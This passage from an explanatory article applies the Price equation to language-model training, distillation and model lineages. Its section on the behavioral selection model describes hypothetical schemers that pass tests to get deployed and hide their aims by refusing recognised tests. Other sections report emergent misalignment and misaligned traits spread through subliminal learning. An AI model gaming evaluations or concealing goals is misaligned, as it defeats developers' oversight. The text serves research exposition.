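The first term does not depend on q′. The sum in the second is the divergence of q′ from q\*, so J is highest when q′ equals q\*. At that optimum, the fitness of an output is

w(y) = q\*(y)/q(y) = exp(r(y)/β)/Z

A text's length and the claims it agrees with are the same whichever model writes it. Δz is therefore zero for any trait that depends only on the prompt and the text, and the whole change in the mean is Cov(w, z).

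In an invented example, a user makes a false claim and the model has three possible replies. With β = 1.44, each extra point of reward doubles exp(r/β), and Z is 2.

| Reply | Share before | Reward | Fitness w | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the claim | 0.25 | 2 | 2 | 0.50 |
| Corrects it gently | 0.25 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Corrects it bluntly | 0.50 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

Agreement rises from 0.25 to 0.50, and the selection term is 0.25. With many prompts, each has its own Z, so fitness averages 1 within every prompt. Answers to an easy question therefore gain no share from answers to a hard one, even if they all earn high rewards.

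The within-unit term is zero because of the mapping, so it would be zero under any kind of training. If the developer had fine-tuned the model on human-written answers, w would still be q′/q, and the selection term would still equal the entire change. Reinforcement learning adds an explanation of w, which at the optimum depends only on an output's reward and on Z.

### Best-of-n sampling

A developer can also select outputs without changing the weights. In best-of-n sampling, the software draws n outputs for a prompt and keeps the one with the highest reward. Let F(r) be the reward's cumulative distribution function, the probability that a random output scores r or less. If ties are impossible, an output with reward r beats the other n − 1 draws with probability F(r)^(n−1). It could have been any of the n draws, so its expected fitness is

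w = n F(r)^(n−1)

With n = 4, the best possible output has a fitness of 4, one at the 90th percentile has 2.9, and one at the median has 0.5. In any particular draw, the output that is kept has a fitness of 4 and the other three have 0. Fitness here depends only on the ranking of rewards, so doubling every reward would not affect best-of-n sampling, but it would square exp(r/β) in the previous formula and so strengthen the selection.

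Developers sometimes fine-tune a model on the chosen outputs so that it produces similar ones at the first attempt. Suppose the software draws two replies to the false claim in the example and keeps the better one. It keeps an agreeing reply whenever at least one of the two agrees, so the agreeing share among the chosen replies is 1 − 0.75², or 0.44, and the selection term is 0.44 − 0.25, or 0.19. If the fine-tuned model then agrees in only 0.40 of its replies, imperfect imitation contributes a within-unit term of −0.04.

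This calculation treats the chosen replies as the parents of the fine-tuned model's replies, so a correction can descend from an agreeing reply. If an analyst instead matched identical replies, the agreeing reply would have a fitness of 0.40/0.25 = 1.6, the selection term would be 0.15, and the within-unit term would be zero. The first mapping is more useful to a developer deciding whether to change the choice of training examples or how well the model imitates them, because it separates the two.

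### Where actual training departs from the formula

The exponential formula describes the end point of an ideal optimisation, and many developers do not aim for it. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared six training algorithms and, following two existing recipes, removed the penalty from those runs. Without a penalty, all models that always earn the highest reward are equally good, whichever of the top-scoring outputs they prefer, so the formula no longer gives a unique answer.

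The model also learns only from the outputs it happens to sample, eight per prompt in those runs. The ideal optimum multiplies the probability of every correct answer, including one with a probability of one in a million, but a real run will probably never sample that answer. For example, GRPO, a widely used algorithm, scores each output in a group sampled for the same prompt by subtracting the group's mean reward from the output's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight answers are correct and earn 1 while the rest earn 0, the correct answers score 1.73 and the others −0.58. If all eight fail, every score is zero. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that the prompt then contributes nothing to the reward-driven part of the update.

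PPO, an older algorithm, divides the new probability of each token (a word or piece of a word) by the old one, which gives a ratio that resembles w. It removes the incentive to push this ratio beyond a narrow range around 1, so a single update achieves only a small part of the full reweighting.

Gradient steps are also slower than selection to increase rare outputs. Suppose a prompt has two possible replies, and the one with probability p earns more reward. If fitness rises in proportion to reward, selection increases p at a rate proportional to p(1 − p), which is about 25 times smaller at p = 0.01 than at p = 0.5. The corresponding ratio for the gradient step in the earlier two-action example was about 640.

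All of a model's outputs depend on the same weights, so an update that makes one answer more likely also changes the probabilities of answers the model never sampled, including answers to other prompts. The fitness of these answers changes even though they earned no reward. At this level, Cov(w, z) therefore includes the side effects of training as well as the direct effects of reward.

### Grouping outputs into types

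Long outputs almost never recur. If each token in a 500-token answer has a probability of two thirds, the whole answer has a probability of about 1 in 10⁸⁸. Samples taken from a model before and after training will therefore share hardly any long outputs. Nearly every earlier output will have a fitness of zero, and nearly every later one will be an entrant, a unit with no parent. Calculating exact probabilities avoids this problem but produces unwieldy numbers. If training makes each token of a 1,000-token answer 1 per cent more likely, the answer's fitness is 1.01¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 21,000.

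The usual remedy is to group outputs into types, such as all answers that agree with the user or all solutions with the same final result. The choice of grouping affects the decomposition. In the table of three replies, let the trait be politeness, which is 1 for agreement and gentle correction and 0 for blunt correction. Mean politeness rises from 0.50 to 0.75, and three groupings decompose this rise differently.

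| Units | Selection term | Within-unit term |
|---|---|---|
| The three replies separately | 0.25 | 0 |
| Agreeing replies and corrections | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| All replies as one type | 0 | 0.25 |

In the second row, corrections lose share to agreeing replies, which are always polite. The average politeness of corrections also rises from one third to one half, because gentle corrections become more common relative to blunt ones. This rise counts as within-unit change in the equation, although the reward produced it in the same way as the shift from corrections to agreeing replies.

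An analyst can fix the result in advance through the choice of grouping. If outputs are grouped by the trait itself, all outputs of a type have the same trait value, so the within-unit term is zero. Putting all outputs in one type makes the selection term zero. A grouping is informative only if the analyst has a separate reason for it. In mathematics, for example, one could group solutions by method and ask whether accuracy rose because better methods became more common or because the model made fewer mistakes with each method.

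It can also be hard to tell whether an output type is new. Before training, a language model normally gives every possible text a probability above zero, so anything it writes after training has a parent. However, software often excludes the least likely tokens, which lowers some of those probabilities to zero. A sample can also miss a rare type. A type with a probability of 0.001 has a 77 per cent chance of not appearing in 256 samples. If training raises its probability to 0.5, an analyst who knows both probabilities will record a fitness of 500, while an analyst with only the samples will usually record an entrant.

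### Whether reinforcement learning adds new abilities

This ambiguity is central to a dispute about reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks whether an answer is correct or whether code passes its tests. RLVR makes models better at mathematics and programming, but researchers disagree about whether models learn to solve problems they could not solve before or only become more reliable at finding solutions they could already produce.

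Yue and colleagues compared trained models with their starting models on mathematics, programming and problems with images. Most of the starting models for mathematics came from the Qwen2.5 family and had 7 to 32 billion parameters. They measured pass@k, the proportion of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the starting models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter starting model solved about 9 per cent more problems than its trained version at k = 128. In a separate experiment, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent while pass@256 fell.

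An example with two problems shows how these results can occur together. Suppose a base model answers the first correctly 30 per cent of the time and the second 2 per cent of the time, and training raises the first rate to 90 per cent and lowers the second to zero. Average pass@1 rises from 0.16 to 0.45, but average pass@256 falls from almost 1 to 0.5 because the model no longer answers the second problem correctly. In Price equation terms, training eliminated a rare output type and made a common one more common.

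A correct final answer can be a lucky guess, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning on the hardest problems that the models solved in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. The base model solved 25 of these, and for 24 it produced at least one sound chain of reasoning. They also found that the base model assigned the trained model's answers about as much probability as the likelier of its own answers. They concluded that the trained model's reasoning was already present in the base model. The probability comparison covered only two problems, with 16 answers from each model, so it is much weaker evidence than the pass@k curves.

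The loss of solvable problems does not fit the exponential formula. If correct answers earn 1 and all others earn 0, the fitness of a correct answer is exp(1/β)/Z, which is never below 1. An ideal reweighting therefore cannot make any of the training problems harder to solve. The losses must come from how real training departs from the ideal, such as through small samples or updates for one problem that disturb the answers to another. Adding a small penalty for leaving the reference model did not help in experiments by Yue and colleagues, where pass@1 stayed about the same and pass@128 was much lower.

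Later work has looked separately at the problems that models gain and lose. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) took problems that the base model had failed to solve in 256 attempts and retested them during standard training. A "non-trivial fraction" became solvable, including some on a benchmark outside the training data, but a growing number of other problems stopped being solvable. Overall pass@256 can therefore fall even when the model learns to solve new problems. In *Flat-RLVR* (2026), a model trained with GRPO lost the ability to solve 6.3 per cent of the problems that the base model could solve and newly solved 5.4 per cent.

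Some of this movement may be chance. A problem that a model solves once in a thousand attempts will count as solvable in about 23 per cent of tests with 256 attempts, so it can appear to enter or leave the solvable set without any training. Testing the base model twice would show how much movement to expect from chance.

The clearest gains come from adding another model's outputs. Cai and colleagues looked for problems that a model solved rarely or never in 256 attempts, trained it on a stronger model's worked solutions to 20 of them, and then applied GRPO. They repeated this for three rounds. Average pass@256 across five models rose by 9.8 percentage points, whereas it fell by 0.5 points with ordinary RLVR. Yue and colleagues had also found that a model trained on a stronger model's solutions did better than its base model at every k. Training can therefore extend what a model solves, but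 the new solutions may descend from the stronger model's outputs rather than come from reinforcement learning.

*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) recommends separating three goals: preserving rare correct answers, strengthening reliable ones and discovering new ones. With output types as units, preserving an answer means keeping its fitness above zero, strengthening it means raising its fitness above 1, and discovery means adding entrants. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) examined whether models' internal representations of arithmetic errors changed. It found that RLVR improved behaviour by changing the distribution of final outputs and left those representations largely unchanged.

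As of late 2026, these experiments suggest that standard RLVR mostly redistributes probability among answers the base model could already give, with both gains and losses on the hardest problems. They do not establish a fixed limit. Cai and colleagues cite earlier replies in which longer, carefully controlled training extended the range of solvable problems, and Yue and colleagues left open whether much more training would do the same. Both groups' main experiments also used models far smaller than the leading commercial systems.

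### Cognitive patterns

Rewarding one answer can change a model's replies to other prompts. A list of outputs records these changes but does not explain them. They may be caused by a disposition inside the model, such as a tendency to please the user, and some researchers describe training as selection among dispositions.

In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (December 2025), Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris use the cognitive pattern as their unit. A cognitive pattern is a computation within an AI system that influences its actions, such as a circuit that makes a robot more likely to grab nearby trash. A pattern's influence is how much the system's actions would differ without it, and a pattern is selected when its influence increases. If grabbing trash earns reward, reinforcement learning strengthens the circuits that led the robot to do so.

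The central prediction is that patterns gain influence if they lead to behaviour that causes their own selection. For a coding agent that earns reward by passing tests, at least three kinds of motivation could cause their own selection equally well. A reward-seeker wants the reward itself. A schemer wants something later, such as long-term power, and passes the tests so that developers will deploy it. A "kludge" is a mixture of narrower motives that together happen to earn full reward in training. All three could behave identically during training but very differently afterwards.

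Reward alone therefore cannot determine which motivation a system ends up with. Mallen and Shlegeris also include priors, their term for influences other than selection on behaviour, such as habits from pre-training or a tendency of training to favour simpler patterns. Developers' tests add more selection. If a test offers high reward for doing something harmful, a reward-seeker may do it and reveal itself, while a schemer that recognises the test has a reason to refuse. In the original article, Mallen and Shlegeris warn that their model may be of little use if early training determines which behaviours a system later tries. A clarification in May 2026 added that the model leaves out a system's own reflection on its motives, which might be the main cause of those motives.

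A footnote in the original article gives an example of how to measure a pattern's influence. Researchers would disable the pattern, for example by setting certain weights to zero, and calculate the KL divergence between the model's action probabilities with and without it. If a model agrees with a false claim with probability 0.6, or 0.3 when the pattern is disabled, the pattern's influence is 0.18. If training raises the first probability to 0.8 and leaves the second at 0.3, the influence becomes 0.58.

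Influence has roughly tripled, but 0.58/0.18 is not a fitness, because influences do not divide behaviour into shares that add up to 1. If either of two patterns is enough to make a model agree, disabling only one changes nothing, so each has an influence of zero, even though disabling both would end the agreement. The Price equation also requires the mean trait to be a weighted average of the units' own traits, and nobody has shown that a model's behaviour is a weighted average of what its patterns would do separately.

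Counting the patterns is just as hard. Mallen and Shlegeris note that their definition of a motivation can describe any behaviour, because one can always posit a separate motive for each action in each context. They consider this flexibility useful because it lets one model cover both goals and simple habits. But it is a serious obstacle for the Price equation, because the same system could be described as having a few units or millions of them.

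### Personas

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), researchers at Anthropic, proposed a different internal unit, the persona, in *The Persona Selection Model*. They argue that a language model learns to imitate many personas in pre-training, because predicting text requires predicting what its writers and characters would say. In their account, later training brings out and refines one persona, the Assistant, and chatbot users mainly interact with it.

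According to the persona model, training on an example should make the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give that answer to that prompt, including in other situations. This would explain emergent misalignment, in which models trained to write insecure code in reply to ordinary requests went on to express a desire to harm people. Someone who secretly inserts security flaws is more likely than other programmers to have harmful aims. The effect disappears if the training prompts explicitly ask for insecure code, because writing it then reveals nothing about the writer's character.

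Marks and colleagues also discuss a stricter view, in which fine-tuning resembles Bayesian updating, the standard rule for revising probabilities given evidence. Bayesian updating has the form of the Price equation's selection term, though they do not use the equation. The units are hypotheses about the Assistant's character, and each hypothesis's share is its probability. Its fitness is the probability that such a character would produce the training example, divided by the average of that probability over all the hypotheses.

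For example, suppose a model initially assigns a probability of 0.9 to an honest Assistant and 0.1 to a malicious one. The honest character would insert a security flaw with probability 0.1 and the malicious one with probability 0.9, so the average probability is 0.18. Dividing each character's probability by this average gives fitnesses of about 0.56 and 5, and after one example with such a flaw each character has a share of 0.5. If only the malicious character ever expresses a wish to harm people, and does so in 40 per cent of relevant answers, the overall rate rises from 0.04 to 0.20, giving a selection term of 0.16. If the prompt had asked for insecure code and both characters would have written it with probability 0.9, both fitnesses would be 1 and nothing would change.

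The behavioral selection model also supports changing the prompts, but for a different reason. If the instructions permit the behaviour that earns reward, a motive to follow instructions can earn full reward, so training is less likely to replace it with another motive. The method's success therefore does not show which account is right. The two accounts differ more clearly over training that rewards behaviour unlike that of any familiar character. The behavioral selection model predicts that whatever patterns earn the reward will gain influence, whereas the persona model would give little basis for predicting a disposition without a precedent in the pre-training data.

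Marks and colleagues consider the Bayesian view somewhat too strong for the evidence and are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour personas explain. In one of their experiments, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed an unfinished message from a user who was about to toss a coin to decide between a task Claude prefers and a harmful one. The model wrote the result that led to the preferred task 88 per cent of the time and the other result 1 per cent of the time. Before post-training, the same model typically gave each result a probability of about 50 per cent. The Assistant's preferences had influenced what the model wrote as the user, so even the boundary between the Assistant and the rest of the model is uncertain.

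Nobody has measured the persona shares that the Price equation would require. Researchers have found directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to traits such as sycophancy, and can strengthen or weaken a trait by changing the activity along them. These directions form a continuous space, and a model can express several traits at once to different degrees. Someone would have to divide that space into separate personas before counting them, and the division would affect whether a small shift counted as selection of a neighbouring persona or as change within the same one.

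Sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into simpler features, come closer to supplying a parent-offspring mapping. An autoencoder built for a pre-trained model often still works after post-training, so researchers can identify many of the same features in both versions. They could treat a feature's strength as a trait z and measure its change, but could not calculate w from it, because the strength is not a share of a population.

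## Fine-tuned, merged and distilled models as lineages

Published models often have a record of descent, unlike personas and internal features. A developer who fine-tunes someone else's model starts with a copy of its weights, and many developers name the original model on the page where they publish the result. An analyst can use these records as a parent-offspring mapping, as with the copying records for runs A to D.

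Biologists rarely have such records. Applying the Price equation precisely requires tracking every lineage in every generation, which Mirmomeni, Punch and Adami (2014) considered essentially impossible for living populations. In *Is information a selectable trait?*, they therefore applied it to self-replicating computer programs, and even then they limited most of their populations to 400 programs to keep the tracking manageable. There are far more published models than that, but their records are less complete.

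### Family trees on Hugging Face

Hugging Face is a website where developers share models. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) analysed all 1.86 million models on the site at the time. Uploaders can tag a model with the name of the model it came from and the method used, and each tag links a parent to a child. Besides fine-tunes and merges, the tags cover quantizations, which store the weights less precisely to save memory, and adapters, which add a small set of weights.

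The links form family trees of very different shapes. One tree begins with a language model from IBM and contains 147 models over five generations. The IBM model has 18 children, 13 of them quantizations, and only two of the 18 have children of their own. Some other trees are nearly 40 generations deep.

Laufer and colleagues treated each model's metadata as its DNA. The metadata is a short structured text that lists details such as the licence, supported languages, task and software library. They measured the "genetic" similarity of two models by counting the terms in each text, giving rare terms more weight, and comparing the results. They also compared the texts letter by letter and repeated the analysis on model cards, the longer documents that describe models to users. All the measures led to the same broad conclusions.

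Members of a family resembled each other more than randomly paired models did. However, two fine-tuned children of the same parent resembled each other more than either resembled the parent. If children inherited a parent's terms with random changes, we would expect siblings to resemble each other less than they resemble the parent, because changes in either sibling could separate them. Laufer and colleagues concluded that fine-tuned models tend to depart from their parents in similar directions.

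Suppose fine-tuning shifts a numerical trait by the same amount s in every child of a parent and also adds an independent random change with mean zero and variance σ². The average squared difference is then s² + σ² between parent and child, and 2σ² between siblings, so siblings are closer to each other than to their parent whenever s² is larger than σ². The within-unit term averages the changes over many models. Random changes largely cancel in that average but the common shift does not, so the term can be large.

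Shifts in licence and language mostly did not cancel out across model families. About 15 per cent of 320,065 parent-child links involved a change of licence. Laufer and colleagues found an ordering of the twenty most common licences in which 84 per cent of the changes between them ran in the same direction. Models tended to move from restrictive licences, such as those of Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama, to permissive ones, even where the parent's terms may not have allowed it. Children also listed fewer languages than their parents, and the changes ran strongly towards English.

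These results concern change from parent to child, and a population as a whole can change in the opposite direction. In an invented example, model X has a restrictive licence and eight children, and model Y has a permissive licence and two children. Two of X's children switch to a permissive licence, and none of Y's do. If z is 1 for a permissive licence and 0 otherwise, its mean is the permissive share, which falls from 0.50 among the parents to 0.40 among the children. The within-unit term is +0.20 because every change of licence was from restrictive to permissive, but the selection term is −0.30 because the restrictive model had four times as many children. Mann derived a version of the equation for categories such as licences, which tracks the whole distribution instead of one share at a time.

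The direction of change also depends on how many parents hold each licence. If 1,000 links start from Gemma licences and 100 from MIT licences, and a tenth of each group switches to the other, 100 links change from Gemma to MIT and 10 from MIT to Gemma. These counts suit the within-unit term, which includes every link, but they do not show that an individual developer is more likely to drop a Gemma licence than an MIT one.

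### What the metadata leaves out

A model's metadata does not record its answers. A fine-tuned model can keep all its parent's tags while agreeing with twice as many false claims, and a model tagged only as English can still answer in French. To measure the within-unit term for agreement with false claims, researchers would have to test the parents and children. They could use the tags only to decide which models to compare.

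Some of the similarity between siblings may come from shared software. About 30 per cent of the derived models' cards contain a phrase such as "automatically generated", and two developers who use the same fine-tuning library may produce similar records even if their models differ. Large families also dominate the comparison because the sampling method weighted each family by its number of sibling pairs, and a parent with 500 children contributes 124,750 pairs.

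The records also have gaps. Tags are optional, so many related models have no link between them. Laufer and colleagues counted two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen1.5 as unrelated because each appears on the site as its own base model. The data come from a single snapshot, which leaves out models that developers had already deleted. An analyst could use upload dates to reconstruct an earlier population for the Price equation, but would miss some of the deleted models. Most parents also remain on the site after being copied, so they would count as survivors in a later population.

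### Inferring undocumented descent

Nobody checks the tags that developers do provide, and researchers have begun to infer descent from the models themselves. *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (Shang, Li et al., January 2026) describes a test for whether one model is a fine-tuned version of another. The test subtracts the suspected child's weights from the parent's and adds the difference to the weights the parent had before its own training. The resulting third network is meant to capture what fine-tuning changed. All three networks respond to the same set of probes, and a program converts each network's responses into a list of numbers. If the models are related, a small network trained on families with known histories should be able to combine the lists from the child and the third network into something close to the parent's list.

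In families of ResNet-18, a small image classifier, similarity scores clustered at 0.83 to 0.88 for parents, 0.54 to 0.57 for grandparents and 0.39 to 0.45 for great-grandparents. Unrelated models mostly scored below 0.20. The test requires the weights of both models, the parent's initial weights and suitable probe data, so it is best suited to checking a specific claim, such as a company's complaint that a rival has copied its model.

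In *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference*, Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues (2026) tried to recover whole trees without seeing any weights, using the probabilities that each model assigns to given answers. Fine-tuning on a task raises the probability of that task's training answers, and later descendants tend to inherit the increase. A child should therefore differ from its true parent on only one task and from its grandparent on two.

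Their main method, TRACE-Edge, uses this to score every ordered pair of models. The score is the largest increase on any task minus either the second-largest increase or the size of the largest decrease, whichever is greater. For example, if a model gains 0.50 on mathematics relative to one candidate parent and the largest change on any other task is 0.02, the score is 0.48. If it gains 0.50 on mathematics and 0.30 on summarising relative to another candidate, the score is 0.20. TRACE-Edge then finds the tree with the highest total score. A second method, TRACE-Set, lists the tasks in each model's apparent history and looks for a parent whose list is one task shorter.

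Ogawa and colleagues tested both methods on 25 trees of seven or nine models each. The table gives the average proportion of models assigned to the correct parent.

| Method | Probes from the training data | New probes of the same kind |
|---|---|---|
| Assign every model to the root | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Compare the models' outputs | 0.62 | 0.51 |
| TRACE-Set | 0.84 | 0.50 |
| TRACE-Edge | 0.74 | 0.56 |

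With new probes, even the best method assigned almost half the models to the wrong parent. When the weights were available, the distances between them were enough to identify every linked pair, but not which model in each pair was the parent.

The setting was also easier than the real world. Each model was fine-tuned from a single parent on one task, so the trees contained no merges, and training settings were the same throughout each tree. No intermediate models were missing, and in the main tests the program was given the root and the full list of possible tasks.

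Errors in the mapping don't change the total, but they shift part of it between the selection term and the within-unit term. Suppose an analyst of runs A to D linked 26 per cent of the later models to parents picked at random. On average, fitness differences would shrink by 26 per cent, so the selection term would fall from 0.10 to 0.074 and the within-unit term would rise from 0.15 to 0.176. Real errors are less random, because a method is more likely to confuse close relatives. A method can also be biased towards one direction of change. TRACE-Edge tends to choose a parent that fits one task less well than its child does, so if the trait is fit to those tasks, the inferred mapping will tend to make Δz positive.

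If model P gave rise to Q and Q to R, an analyst who starts from P can correctly treat R as P's descendant without knowing about Q. But if a developer picked Q from several versions of P, an analysis that omits Q will count that choice as within-unit change, like the earlier choice among copies of D.

### Merged models

Averaging the weights of two models with the same architecture produces a merged model with two parents. Laufer and colleagues compared merging to sexual reproduction and excluded merged models from their similarity analysis, partly because they were much rarer than other kinds of derived model.

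The ordinary Price equation can still accommodate merges because, as Frank noted, a descendant with several ancestors can be divided among them in fractions. Suppose the earlier population contains models A and D, with trait values of 0.10 and 0.40. The later population contains an equal merge of A and D, at 0.20, and a fine-tuned version of D, at 0.50. If A and D each receive half of the merge, A has 0.5 descendants and D has 1.5. The mean trait value rises by 0.10, from 0.25 to 0.35. The selection term accounts for 0.075 of this rise and the within-unit term for the other 0.025. The within-unit term comes entirely from A's half of the merge, because D's descendants average 0.40, the same as D.

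The proportions used in the averaging are an obvious choice for the fractions, but they describe the weights and not the behaviour. The merge in this example agrees with false claims in 0.20 of answers, although its parents' average is 0.25. Some recipes do not supply usable fractions at all. Shang and colleagues describe a technique called task arithmetic, in which a developer calculates what fine-tuning added to a base model's weights and then adds or removes that difference. If A and D are both fine-tuned versions of base model B, adding both differences to B gives

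B + (A − B) + (D − B) = A + D − B

The proportions are 1, 1 and −1. They add up to 1, but B cannot receive −1 of a descendant.

### A student with one parent by weights and another by data

In distillation, one parent supplies the student's starting weights and the other writes the answers the student trains on. Suppose the first parent, A, agrees with false claims in 10% of its answers, the second, D, in 40%, and the trained student in 35%. If A and D make up the parent population and the student is the whole offspring population, the mean rate rises from 25% to 35%.

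| Rule of descent | Fitness of A | Fitness of D | Selection term | Within-unit term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By weights | 2 | 0 | −0.15 | +0.25 |
| By data | 0 | 2 | +0.15 | −0.05 |

If the parent is the model that supplied the starting weights, the developer picked the less agreeable model and training then made it much more agreeable. If the parent is the model that supplied the training data, the developer picked the more agreeable model and the student copied it imperfectly. Both accounts fit the same events, but the first suggests changing the training and the second suggests choosing a different teacher.

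An analyst can also divide the parentage. Let α be the share that goes to D. The fitnesses are 2(1 − α) for A and 2α for D, so

Cov(w, z) = 0.10(1 − α) + 0.40α − 0.25 = 0.30α − 0.15

The within-unit term is the rest of the change, 0.25 − 0.30α. The selection term is negative for α below one half and positive for α above one half.

If α is set by resemblance, the trait determines the mapping that is supposed to explain it, and the same model can have different parentage for different traits. The student's rate of agreement is five sixths of the way from A's to D's, so α would be 5/6, which makes the within-unit term zero. But if A, D and the student had accuracies of 0.80, 0.60 and 0.75, the student would be only a quarter of the way from A to D, and α based on accuracy would be 1/4.

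### Counting links

In *Generalization of the Price Equation for Evolutionary Change*, Kerr and Godfrey-Smith (2009) derived an equation that allows any pattern of links between ancestors and descendants, including none. It can be derived by averaging over links instead of units.

Suppose there are n ancestors, n′ descendants and L links between them, and each unit counts equally within its population. Let cᵢ be the number of links from ancestor i, and dⱼ the number of links to descendant j. Dividing each count by its average gives

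uᵢ = cᵢ/(L/n) and vⱼ = dⱼ/(L/n′)

so u and v both have a mean of 1. Now take the trait of the ancestor at the start of each link and average over all L links. An ancestor with three links enters this average three times, so the result is

(1/L) Σ cᵢzᵢ = E(uz) = z̄ + Cov(u, z)

The average trait of the descendants at the other ends of the links is

(1/L) Σ dⱼz′ⱼ = E′(vz′) = z̄′ + Cov′(v, z′)

where the prime on E and Cov means that they are taken over the descendants. Subtracting the first average from the second gives the average change along a link, written avg(Δz). Rearranging gives

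Δz̄ = Cov(u, z) − Cov′(v, z′) + avg(Δz)

The first term measures selection among ancestors. The second corrects for descendants that have more or fewer links than average. If every descendant has exactly one parent, v is always 1, so the second term disappears and the equation becomes the ordinary Price equation.

The merge example has three links, from A and D to the merge and from D to its fine-tuned version. The selection term is 0.05, the correction adds 0.05, and the average change along the links is zero. The fractional method, which divides the merge into halves, gave a selection term of 0.075 and a transmission term of 0.025. The results differ because the link average counts the merge twice, once for each parent, while the fractional method counts it once.

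Linking the distilled student to both parents gives A and D equal fitness. The selection term is then zero, and the whole rise of 0.10 is change along links, as when α is set to one half. Drawing two equal links therefore assumes that each parent contributed half.

### Entrants

The equation also covers entrants, which have no links. Suppose the later population contains the four trained copies of C and D, two at 0.40 and two at 0.60, plus a model at 0.30 that another team trained from scratch. The mean is 0.46, a rise of 0.21 from the original 0.25. The selection term is still 0.10 and the average change along links 0.15. The entrant lowers the later mean from 0.50 to 0.46, so the correction is −0.04.

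Frank's simplified version gives a different answer. If a fraction p of the later population are entrants with an average trait of z̄\*, then

Δz̄ = (1 − p)[Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz)] + p(z̄\* − z̄)

where w is calculated from the other descendants alone. With p equal to 0.2, the selection term becomes 0.08, the within-unit term becomes 0.12, and the entrant contributes 0.2 × (0.30 − 0.25) = +0.01. Frank's version compares the entrant with the earlier population, where it would have been above average. Kerr and Godfrey-Smith's version compares it with the other members of the later population, where it is below average. An analyst has to say which comparison matters, and the same choice arises when new products enter a market.

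A model can also be partly an entrant. *The Mathematics of Evolution* (2022), which extends Kerr and Godfrey-Smith's equation to continuous populations, allows for a child with two parents, only one of which is accounted for. An example is a student with a documented base model and an undisclosed teacher. An analyst could assign the share of the student's parentage that comes from the teacher's data to an unknown source, instead of assigning all of its parentage to the base model.

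### Degrees of membership and descent

Borgstede's version, in which descent comes in degrees, treats membership of the two populations in the same way. A model can belong partly to the earlier population and partly to the later one, which could suit a model that people used throughout both periods. Let φᵢ be unit i's share of the earlier population and φ′ⱼ unit j's share of the later one. A weight γᵢⱼ measures how strongly j descends from i, and the weights are scaled so that their average over all pairs is 1. The fitness of i is its average link to the later population:

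wᵢ = Σⱼ φ′ⱼγᵢⱼ

The same weights predict each later trait from the earlier ones, as Σᵢ φᵢγᵢⱼzᵢ. If δⱼ is the actual trait minus this prediction, averaging over the later population gives

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E′(δ)

For the distilled student, the prediction is 0.10 + 0.30α. If A and D have equal shares of the parentage, the prediction is 0.25 and the student's deviation is 0.10.

In this version the two terms are 0.10 and 0.11 and add up correctly, but an individual δ no longer measures how much a model differs from its parent. Nothing contributes to the prediction for an entrant, so the prediction is zero and the entrant's whole trait of 0.30 counts as deviation. The scaling also raises the predictions for the other models, and each descendant of C, for example, gets a prediction of 0.375, although C was at 0.30.

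Neither equation determines the weights of the links. Borgstede states that they may take arbitrary values and recommends deriving them from a theory of the process. For honeybees, genetics provides that theory. A daughter gets half her genes from each parent, so each link has a weight of 0.5, while a son gets all his genes from his mother. For behaviour that people learn from each other, Borgstede admits that influence will often be hard to measure. Distillation is more like this kind of learning than like bee genetics, and the same difficulty arises when a program writes a new prompt from several older ones.

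### What passes through training data

Experiments on subliminal learning bear on how much a student inherits through data alone. Alex Cloud and colleagues introduced the term in *Subliminal Learning* (2025) for cases in which a teacher's trait reaches a student through seemingly unrelated data. In one experiment, they told a copy of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano to love owls and had it generate sequences of numbers. They filtered out anything except numbers and fine-tuned another copy on the result. When asked for its favourite animal, the student chose owls more than 60 per cent of the time, compared with about 12 per cent before fine-tuning. Students also became more likely to give harmful answers after training on numbers from a misaligned teacher, even though the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666.

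The effect depended on the student's starting weights. Number sequences from a GPT-4.1 nano teacher affected a GPT-4.1 nano student but not a student based on Qwen2.5. Where teacher and student were different models, the effect appeared mainly between OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which reportedly began training from the same initial weights.

Cloud and colleagues gave a mathematical reason, simplified here. Suppose the teacher's weights differ from the shared starting weights by a small vector d. For a given input, let J be the matrix of slopes of the output with respect to the weights. The teacher's output then differs from the untrained student's by approximately Jd. A small gradient step that reduces the squared difference moves the student's weights by a positive multiple of JᵀJd. The dot product of this movement with d is a positive multiple of |Jd|², which cannot be negative. To this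 approximation, imitating the teacher on any input, even one unrelated to the trait, never moves the student's weights away from the teacher's.

For example, let d be (2, 1) and J be (1, −1). Then Jd is 1, and the student moves in the direction (1, −1). Its second weight moves away from the teacher's, but the dot product of this direction with d is 2 − 1 = 1, which is positive, so overall the student moves towards the teacher. If the student had started from unrelated weights, its slopes would be different and the argument would not apply.

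A student doesn't need to share weights with its teacher to learn a trait that the training text displays. If D's answers openly agree with false claims, a student with any starting weights can learn to do the same. Cai and colleagues trained on a stronger model's worked solutions, which likewise passes on methods that appear in the text.

In the owl experiment, how much the student inherited depended on its starting weights as well as the data. The same kind of number sequences had a large effect from one starting point and no detectable effect from another, so a dataset has no fixed share α that an analyst could carry over from one student to the next. Because the effects of the data and the starting weights depend on each other, they also can't be separated into amounts that add up to the total. An analyst would need to know the student's base model, its dataset, which model wrote the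 data, and whether that model shared an ancestor with the student.

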